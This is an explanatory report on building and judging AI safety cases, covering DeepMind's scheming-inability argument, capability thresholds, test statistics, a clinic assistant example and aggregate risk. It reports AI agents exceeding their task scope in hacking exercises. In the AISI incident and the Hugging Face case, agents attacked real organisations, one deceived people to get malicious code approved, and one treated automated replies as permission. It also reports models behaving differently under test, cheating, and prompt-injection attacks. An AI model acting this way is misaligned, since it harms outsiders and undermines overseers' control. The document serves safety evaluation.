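### What reviewers of DeepMind's argument needed to know

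In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's AI models, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and have at least a basic grasp of its own situation, so lacking either ability would prevent the harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini fell short.

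Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but they could not establish some basic facts about what DeepMind was claiming.

Testing the claim required knowing what the system was, but DeepMind's paper did not describe its parts or how they fit together. The "AI model" might have been the language model alone, or it might have included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The difference could affect the result, since a model that retains nothing between sessions may fail at a long deception that it could carry out with long-term memory.

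The reviewers also needed to know where people would use the model. The paper said "internal deployment" but gave few details about which teams would use it, for what, and under whose supervision. That could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

The paper also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the argument had informed a decision to release Gemini or was only research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field as much as to DeepMind.

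DeepMind's argument about Gemini was meant to hold in any setting. But a model needs to hide its actions only if someone is watching, so the argument depended on how Gemini was supervised as well as on the model itself.

The reviewers doubted, too, that severe harm requires such skilled concealment. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. An AI system with similar access might do as much damage with one bad change that its supervisors failed to catch. (The reviewers' other main example, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a software error, falls below their own billion-dollar line.)

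Barrett and colleagues considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked this skill in the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack the skill in real work.

Finally, the reviewers wanted to know when the argument would stop being valid, and asked for a statement of what behaviour would invalidate it. They said Google assumed that if one model stayed below its warning level, so would any others it developed before the next regular round of tests. But a model that understands its own situation is a more useful product, so Google had a commercial reason to develop one of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

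### Why danger is easier to show than safety

One intolerable use is enough to refute the claim that a model is safe without restrictions. Similarly, one successful break-in to a well-protected computer is enough to show that a model has that ability, but a failed attempt could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions.

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.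 It had also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

Two successes like these would not automatically meet the threshold, which refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation. But it would have been harder to defend concluding that Astra was below the threshold. Either of two abilities is enough to reach the Critical level, so OpenAI would have had to argue that Astra lacked both.

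Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for help with chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains them in plain terms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, applies them to that model.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Developer's judgement in September 2026 |
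|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra reaches it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as falling short |

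Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 is not capable enough to reach the CB-2 threshold. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below the threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce experts. It could not make the same argument about known weapons, so it relies on safeguards for those. The same model therefore needs two kinds of evidence in one field, and calling it "safe for biology" would obscure the difference between them.

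The CB-2 judgement is also less certain than it looks in a table. Anthropic held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It also noted that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human work.

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold has reason to assume that it has. If Anthropic wrongly leaves a model below CB-1, it may release a product that helps someone make a weapon, whereas if it wrongly puts one at CB-1, some biologists will get needless refusals. Those refusals still matter, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computers from attack.

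These thresholds describe what a model can do, which does not settle whether releasing it is acceptable. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, with safeguards and tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. A developer can consistently call a model dangerous without restrictions and acceptable with them, but the claim that it is acceptable depends on the whole system and fails if the safeguards fail. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with filters and monitoring. In its tests of attempts to get round Astra's rules on cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so refusals alone did not stop every attempt.

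### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model that answers biology questions well may be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory, yet developers often infer dangerous abilities from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The versions of the models used in the study did not have the usual safety filters.

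The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The results are statistically compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

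Other results suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the plausible range included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

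This trial supports only a narrow claim. It found no significant increase in how many novices completed those laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models. It did not test later models or include trained biologists, who are better placed to spot a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question. A real project would have been harder, however, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced models.

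The trial is therefore consistent with Anthropic's decision a year later to treat its newer models as CB-1. The trial also measured an average, but a claim about every use must cover even the most capable and determined user.

### What a clean set of tests can rule out

A developer cannot argue that a model is incapable of most everyday failures. Any model that can discuss medicines can say something false about them, so the developer has to estimate how often it does. The evidence usually comes from a broad sample of tests, such as the automated audit in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). That audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, though the company says it still has limits.

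Suppose that a model goes through 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set that chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of tests n without a failure, this bound is about 3/n.

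A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion comparable conversations. Leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users, so a billion conversations is fewer than two per user. The true number of failures might be zero, but 10,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the bound to 300 failures in a billion, the developer would need ten million tests without a failure.

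Even an accurate failure rate across all uses would not show whether 300,000 failures are tolerable, because a wrong date in a letter and a fatal dose each count as one failure.

### When tests do not resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they are a random sample of the conversations people will have. Developers can rarely guarantee either. If they produce 10,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios 100 times each, the model may pass every version of a scenario or fail every version. The 10,000 tests could then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is about 3 in 100.

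The tests may also omit a whole type of conversation. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are in a language the testers left out, and that the model fails in one in ten of those conversations. A billion conversations would then include a million failures, more than three times what the bound permits, but the tests would still show no failures. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without revealing the problem.

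A model may stay within limits in one test and try to get round them in a similar one, so a single good result does not show that it respects limits in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with very hard hacking exercises, in which testers planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked these targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit, since the experiment used only two planted targets. In another test, set mostly in low-stakes office work, Astra met barriers such as a denied request for access and tried to get round them in 19% of runs.

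Attackers make the problem worse because they look for weaknesses and try again after a failure, rather than choosing requests at random. OpenAI's internal tests included attacks that hide instructions in web pages or files to mislead an AI agent, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks of this kind, allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and estimated that 8.5% would succeed. The two tests differ in more than the number of attempts, so neither result gives the model's overall failure rate.

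Easy tests can make a model look better than it is, but unrepresentative tests can also make it look worse. Many of OpenAI's safety tests deliberately use cases that earlier models handled badly, and the company says the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying such a rate by a billion conversations would therefore exaggerate the number of failures.

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may happen more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better under test, even ten million tests without a failure would be poor evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

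A mathematical proof about the model would not depend on sampling. Alur and colleagues note that formal verification, which checks software with such proofs, gives guarantees that testing cannot. However, it works poorly on large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. An engineer can state precisely that a drone must not hit the ceiling, but nobody has written an equally precise rule for when an answer will mislead a patient, so developers still have to test for misleading answers.

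## Testing a claim about one use

Someone who claims that one use of a model is safe has far less to prove than someone who claims that every use is. Suppose a clinic receives 2,000 written messages a month from patients and buys an AI assistant that drafts a reply to each one. A receptionist or nurse reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. To decide whether this use is safe, the clinic can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

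*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. "Staff catch nine in ten serious errors" is a claim, and the results of a trial are evidence for it. The argument is the reason the trial supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. If senior nurses checked the drafts in the trial but receptionists will check them afterwards, the clinic needs a reason to think receptionists will catch as many errors.

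### A safety case for a clinic's assistant

The clinic first defines what the assistant is for, because this determines which mistakes matter. The assistant drafts replies about appointments, repeat prescriptions and test results that a doctor has already reviewed, and it leaves new symptoms to the staff. Messages do not always fit these categories. A patient may ask to move an appointment and add that her chest hurts, so the clinic might require that the whole message go to a nurse whenever it mentions a symptom.

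The users are the staff who check the drafts, but the safety case also has to cover the patients who act on what the assistant writes. The surroundings include the version of the model, the records it can read, the screen where staff approve drafts, and how busy those staff are. *A Structured Approach* gives an example of a claim with such limits: a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources.

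Some of the hazards are obvious, such as an invented appointment date, another patient's test result or a routine reply to an urgent message. Others depend on who receives the reply. "Please don't eat for 12 hours before your blood test" is an ordinary instruction, but it could be dangerous for a patient who takes insulin.

How a safeguard can be verified depends on whether it is imposed from outside the model or relies on the model's own behaviour. An engineer can inspect the software to confirm that it gives the assistant no way to send a message. But if the assistant avoids discussing symptoms only because its developer trained it to, the clinic has to test how reliably it does so. The staff's check is harder to assess than either, because staff may check less carefully late in the day.

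The clinic then needs evidence. Suppose staff sent about three bad replies a month when they wrote every reply themselves, and the clinic has decided that the assistant must do no worse. A trial finds serious errors in 1% of the assistant's drafts, or 20 a month, and staff catch 90% of them. Two bad replies a month would then reach patients, which is below the clinic's limit.

The 90% is the least certain of these numbers. To measure it, the clinic could plant known errors in drafts and count how many the staff find, as long as someone stops the missed ones before they reach a patient. If the staff find 45 out of 50, the true catch rate could reasonably be from about 78% to 97%. That would mean between fewer than one and more than four bad replies a month, so the trial can't show that the assistant meets the limit. The staff would have to find about 180 out of 200 to bring the upper figure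 down to roughly three.

A limit of "no worse than before" also assumes that the old way was acceptable. *A Structured Approach* reviewed 112 studies and found that such claims often rely on a baseline without stating whether anyone had shown it to be safe. If three bad replies a month was already too many, an assistant that sends two may still be unsafe.

In the paper's worked example, a government pilot replaced one of the two people who score each tender (a supplier's bid for a contract) with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On 200 invented tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%. The paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better. But a difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 tenders is less than half a tender, which is too small to support "slightly better".

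"No worse" is easier to defend, although the pilot set the threshold for acceptable disagreement between the AI and its human partner at 5%, well above the human rate. The pilot measured agreement because nobody had definitive correct scores, but agreement doesn't reveal errors that both reviewers make, such as overlooking the same false statement in a bid.

### When the supplier changes the model

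The clinic's evidence is about the model it tested, but the supplier may change that model after the clinic approves it, possibly without notice. The table continues the invented example, in which the limit is three bad replies a month.

| What changes | Drafts with a serious error, per month | Share that staff catch | Bad replies sent, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Staff have less time to check | 20 | 80% | 4 |
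| An update makes the model worse | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| An update makes the model better, and staff check less carefully | 10 | 60% | 4 |

A clinic is most likely to miss the case in the last row. The supplier has halved the error rate, so any test of the model alone would show an improvement, but twice as many bad replies reach patients because the staff have come to trust the drafts.

*A Structured Approach* therefore recommends that a safety case state in advance which changes require a new check. After an update, the clinic would run the same tests on the old and new versions, monitor whether its monthly figures stay within limits it had already set, and keep a way to restore the old version. This seems to be rare, since at most a tenth of the studies in the review connected their safety claims to monitoring the system in use.

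A clinic can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the approved version running until the tests are finished. Without such a term, the safety case may lapse without anyone at the clinic knowing. Checking a sample of sent replies every month would at least limit how long the problem lasts.

### The same advice for different patients

An assistant can have a low average error rate and still work badly for one group of patients. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Safe for Whom?*, using advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked 48 questions of the kind people post on Reddit, with no personal details.

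They also recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each with 14 facts such as income and debt. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to ask for help. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

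When the rater had no client profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale labels "safe". With the profile, the same answers scored 5 or 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same in finance and fell to 4 in health. For those of high vulnerability, it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models.

People tell chatbots about themselves, which could reduce the problem. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice and, separately, asking ordinary users which ones they would mention. The two lists were similar, and for health questions the top five had 4.5 facts in common on average. With the added facts, the score for answers to highly vulnerable clients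 rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the rater gave without the profile.

The main weakness is that o3 rated the answers and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. It may give any answer a lower score when the client is described as poor, ill and alone, whether or not the advice would harm that client. The pattern held for all three models, but o3 scored all three, so this does not rule out a bias in its scoring. The direction of the result is plausible, but Kempermann and colleagues advise caution about its size.

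The clinic is better placed than a chatbot company to deal with this, because it has its patients' records. It could show the person checking a draft that the patient takes insulin. It should also break down its trial results by type of patient. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 monthly messages come from very frail patients, and five of the drafts for them (5%) contain a serious error. If 15 of the other 1,900 drafts do too, the overall rate is still 1%, but a frail patient is more than six times as likely as anyone else to get a draft with a serious error.

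### How the surrounding software changes the result

The clinic also has to test the assistant while it is connected to the clinic's own records and software, because a model's measured ability depends on how it is set up. The ARC Prize Foundation showed this in September 2026 when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available during a long task.

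The foundation treats the first figure as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. Neither figure suits a buyer unless the buyer's software resembles one of the harnesses. The gap between the figures also means that a clinic could make its assistant much more capable without changing the model, for example by adding a memory of earlier conversations. That change may be welcome, but it creates a new system, so a test showing that the old one could not do something no longer applies.

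Other parts of the system can add hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the system-safety view to AI agents. It argues that some risks remain after a developer tests the model alone, and that finding them requires testing the model inside the workflow where people will use it. For example, an assistant that answers perfectly when its appointment book is accurate will still send patients to the wrong place if the book is out of date.

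### Whether a use stays within its limits

All this evidence concerns replies about appointments, prescriptions and reviewed results. The safety case doesn't cover a receptionist who pastes in a list of symptoms and asks what might be causing them, much as a medicine's approval doesn't cover off-label prescribing. The clinic can check its logs for such requests.

An agent, like the model that runs commands in the IT department, can act outside its stated use without anyone asking it to. Ghosh and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to plan a user's day efficiently and cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to do so. Suppose the clinic later allows its assistant to send routine replies itself, move appointments and request records from the local hospital. The assistant might then shorten the waiting list by cancelling the visits of patients who rarely answer messages.

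In 2026, agents went outside their assigned tasks on real computer systems several times, mostly while developers or outside testers were measuring their hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists three cases. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files.

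The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had a case and published the most detail about it. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

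Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions, 21% and 3%, shouldn't be read as failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, since some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

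Less dramatic departures were common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested sometimes cheated in its hacking exercises. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour without endangering anyone, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed parts of the environment were in scope. The main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently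 as a result.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clinic that relies on its agent to ask first should therefore check who answers, because a receptionist who clicks "yes" to every request provides little more protection than the automated reply did.

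OpenAI reached the opposite ranking. From its own tests, it rated Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and Astra never attacked the planted targets in its experiment. Both results may be right, since the two organisations used different tasks, temptations and instructions. The clinic therefore cannot settle which model is better behaved by looking up a published score, because the order may reverse in its own setting.

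### Whether these were failures of system design

Many people would blame the set-up for these incidents rather than the models. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that, given both choices, the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI makes a similar point about Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its production safeguards were off during that test and, judging by later testing, would have prevented the incident.

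AISI's account supports much of this. Its agents reached the internet through a connection that was open to them, without escaping from their sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which they ran. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to stop a run in progress. An ordinary customer would not have received the models in this form.

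But the faulty instruction does not explain everything, since in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. The simulation is better evidence on this point. There, AISI put three OpenAI models through the same kind of test, and the share of runs with a completed attack went from zero to 6.3% to 29.2%. If the design alone were to blame, the three figures should have been about the same. (Some of the increase may come from ability, because an older model might have tried an attack and failed to complete it.)

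The design also assumed, in effect, that the models would probably behave, and a change of model made that assumption false. AISI explains that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also been unclear that models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction not to deceive outsiders. The Hugging Face case is even harder to attribute to missing barriers, because there the agents broke out of the test environment.

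The reply is right that better design would have prevented most of the harm, and probably right that it is the quickest remedy. But a buyer still can't ignore the model, because how strong the barriers need to be depends on how often the agent will test them and how good it is at getting past them, and both vary from model to model.

### What an agent's safety case has to add

A claim about a use that involves an agent therefore needs two kinds of evidence that the clinic did not need for its drafts. It needs evidence of how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, and of what limits the model's access and whether those limits hold when the model tries to exceed them. OpenAI makes a related distinction in its plans for Astra, treating misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as separate risks that its safeguards must cover.

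The two kinds of evidence combine in a simple estimate:

> breaches per month = tasks × share in which the agent tries to exceed its limits × share of those in which the limits fail

Suppose the clinic's agent handles 2,000 tasks a month, and 100 of them meet an obstacle, such as a full appointment book or a refused request for records. In OpenAI's office tests, Astra tried to get round barriers in 19% of runs. Nobody has shown that this figure applies to a clinic, but if it did, the agent would make 19 attempts a month. If the access limits stopped 99% of those, the clinic could expect a breach about every five months.

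That estimate assumes the agent tries once and gives up, but the agents in AISI's incident kept searching for a way through. If the clinic's agent tries ten routes past each obstacle, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, it gets through almost 10% of the time. The clinic would then have nearly two breaches a month, even though its limits block 99% of single attempts.

The limits also have to hold as the model's abilities grow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached their goal of administrative control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to attack, so the results are evidence of their abilities, not of disobedience.

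The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since the models' safeguards were off and no security staff were responding. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, specialists can misjudge what their own test network permits, so a clinic should have someone try to get past its agent's limits before relying on them.

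AISI now says that good containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries. It is restricting internet access in its hacking exercises, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that agents can complete their tasks by the intended route. The clinic could easily copy the last measure. An agent told to book every patient within a week has a reason to look for other ways to do it in a month with too few appointments.

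The clinic can also decide on each permission separately. Staff can reverse a moved appointment if they notice it in time, but they cannot take back a message once a patient has acted on it. So the clinic might let the agent move appointments in the clinic's own calendar, with a receptionist checking a daily list of changes, but still require a person to approve every message. The agent would then need no connection to the hospital's records or the open internet, and the clinic would have fewer limits to test.

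## Adding up the risks of many uses

Suppose 6,000 clinics test their assistants as carefully as this one did, and each stays within the limit of three bad replies a month. Patients across the country could still receive 18,000 bad replies a month. Staff may have sent at least as many before they had assistants, but nobody has decided that 18,000 is tolerable, because each clinic set a limit only for itself.

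A technology can be unsafe as a whole even if each of its uses is safe. For example, a worker who is exposed to the same solvent in the factory and at home may absorb a harmful amount in total, even if neither exposure is harmful alone. If n uses each stay below a limit t, the total harm could be anything up to n × t, and that maximum rises as people find new uses. Calling the whole technology safe therefore requires a limit on total harm. A health ministry could set one and divide it among the clinics that use the technology, but it would have to revise the shares whenever more clinics joined.

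Risk can also build up over time. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for models that anyone can download. Each release may add an acceptable amount of risk to that of older models, yet the additions can compound into a large increase. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 7%, they would almost double it, and a regulator who looked only at the risk each release added might have approved all ten.

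### The expected-harm sum

To add up risks of different kinds, an analyst can estimate the expected harm, which is the average harm over many imagined years:

> expected harm = the sum, over all uses, of (times used × failure rate × harm per failure)

The table gives an invented example of one model with three uses. A spoiled letter counts as one unit of harm, a missed appointment as 10 and a blackout as 100,000.

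| Use | Times used per year | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Booking appointments | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Adjusting a power grid | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| All three | 1,001,001,000 | About 1 in 9 million | | 110.1 | 10,200 |

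One failure in nine million uses is a very low rate, but the grid adjustments, which are only about one in a million of all uses, account for 98% of the expected harm. Halving the failure rate on the grid would cut the total expected harm by 49%, while halving it for letters would cut the total by less than half a percent.

A random sample of ten million uses would include only about ten grid adjustments, with about a 0.1% chance that any of them failed. A developer could therefore run a test this large and learn almost nothing about the safety of grid adjustments, the use that matters most.

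A good record in real use can be just as uninformative. In about 90% of years, no grid adjustment would fail, and the total harm would be around 200 units instead of the expected 10,200. Anyone who judged the model by one of those years would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 50. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 from the record alone, the grid's operator would need about 30,000 adjustments without a failure. That would take 30 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

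The result depends on how much weight the analyst gives a blackout relative to a spoiled letter. If a blackout counted as 1,000 units instead of 100,000, each of the three uses would contribute a third of the expected harm. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore also publish the weights.

The failure rate of a rare and severe use is hard to measure too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast failures too rare to turn up in a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular bad behaviour, rather than counting failures. The highest probability in the sample grows predictably as they add queries, so they can extend the trend to more queries than they have run. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the test, equivalent to going from 10,000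 to ten million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a query without changing its meaning can alter the probability of a harmful answer. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave, though estimates over many queries can approximate the risk on new ones. Neither kind of estimate would help the grid's operator much if all the queries came from people writing letters.

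Multiplying a small rate by a large number of users can also give a false impression of harm. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Some of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. To include this harm in the sum, an analyst would need to know how many people became ill, or recovered more slowly, because they used the chatbot.

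### One model in a hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the systems have nothing in common, their failures are independent. If all the hospitals use the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a failure, all the systems fail together. The middle row of the table shows the case where half the risk comes from a shared fault and half from local causes.

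| How failures occur | Chance that at least one hospital fails | Chance that all fail at once | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Practically zero | 1 |
| Half the risk is shared | 40% | 0.5% | 1 |
| All together | 1% | 1% | 1 |

The 63% comes from 1 − 0.99^100. The expected number of failures is the same in every row because it depends only on each hospital's 1% chance. A hospital that reviewed only its own system would find the same 1% chance in all three cases and could not tell whether a failure would affect one hospital or a hundred.

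The shared model's record would also look better. With independent systems, there would be a failure somewhere in about two years out of three, and the other hospitals could learn from it. With a shared model, the hospitals would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, and they might then have no practice in coping when the model failed everywhere.

A failure may also do more harm when it happens everywhere at once. If one hospital's system breaks down, ambulances can go to the next hospital. If a failure does one unit of harm when neighbouring hospitals can help and ten units when they can't, the expected harm is about one unit a year with independent systems and ten with a shared model. An analyst can still add up the expected harm, but has to let the harm per failure depend on how many hospitals fail together.

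Doctors could take over from a failed model, but they may be out of practice. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This is only a single study. One hospital might accept such a loss, but if it happened in every hospital, the staff who had to replace a failed model would all be less skilled at the same time.

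Hospitals may still have good reason to use a shared model. A large supplier may be able to afford better testing, and one correction can fix a fault for everyone. In the example, a shared model that failed a tenth as often would bring the expected harm back to one unit a year. The hospitals would have to weigh that benefit against the small remaining chance of a disaster affecting all of them.

Different kinds of organisation can depend on the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which creates "single points of failure". A hospital that had planned for the loss of its own system might find that its ambulance service and pharmacy relied on the same model.

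### What research on shared algorithms has found

"Algorithmic monoculture" is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. The economic argument dates from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), society can be worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available to each firm.

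In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure this idea, which they called outcome homogenisation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes it as the extent to which separate systems exclude the same people. The 2022 work supports the hypothesis that systems with shared components, such as the same underlying model, are more likely to do this.

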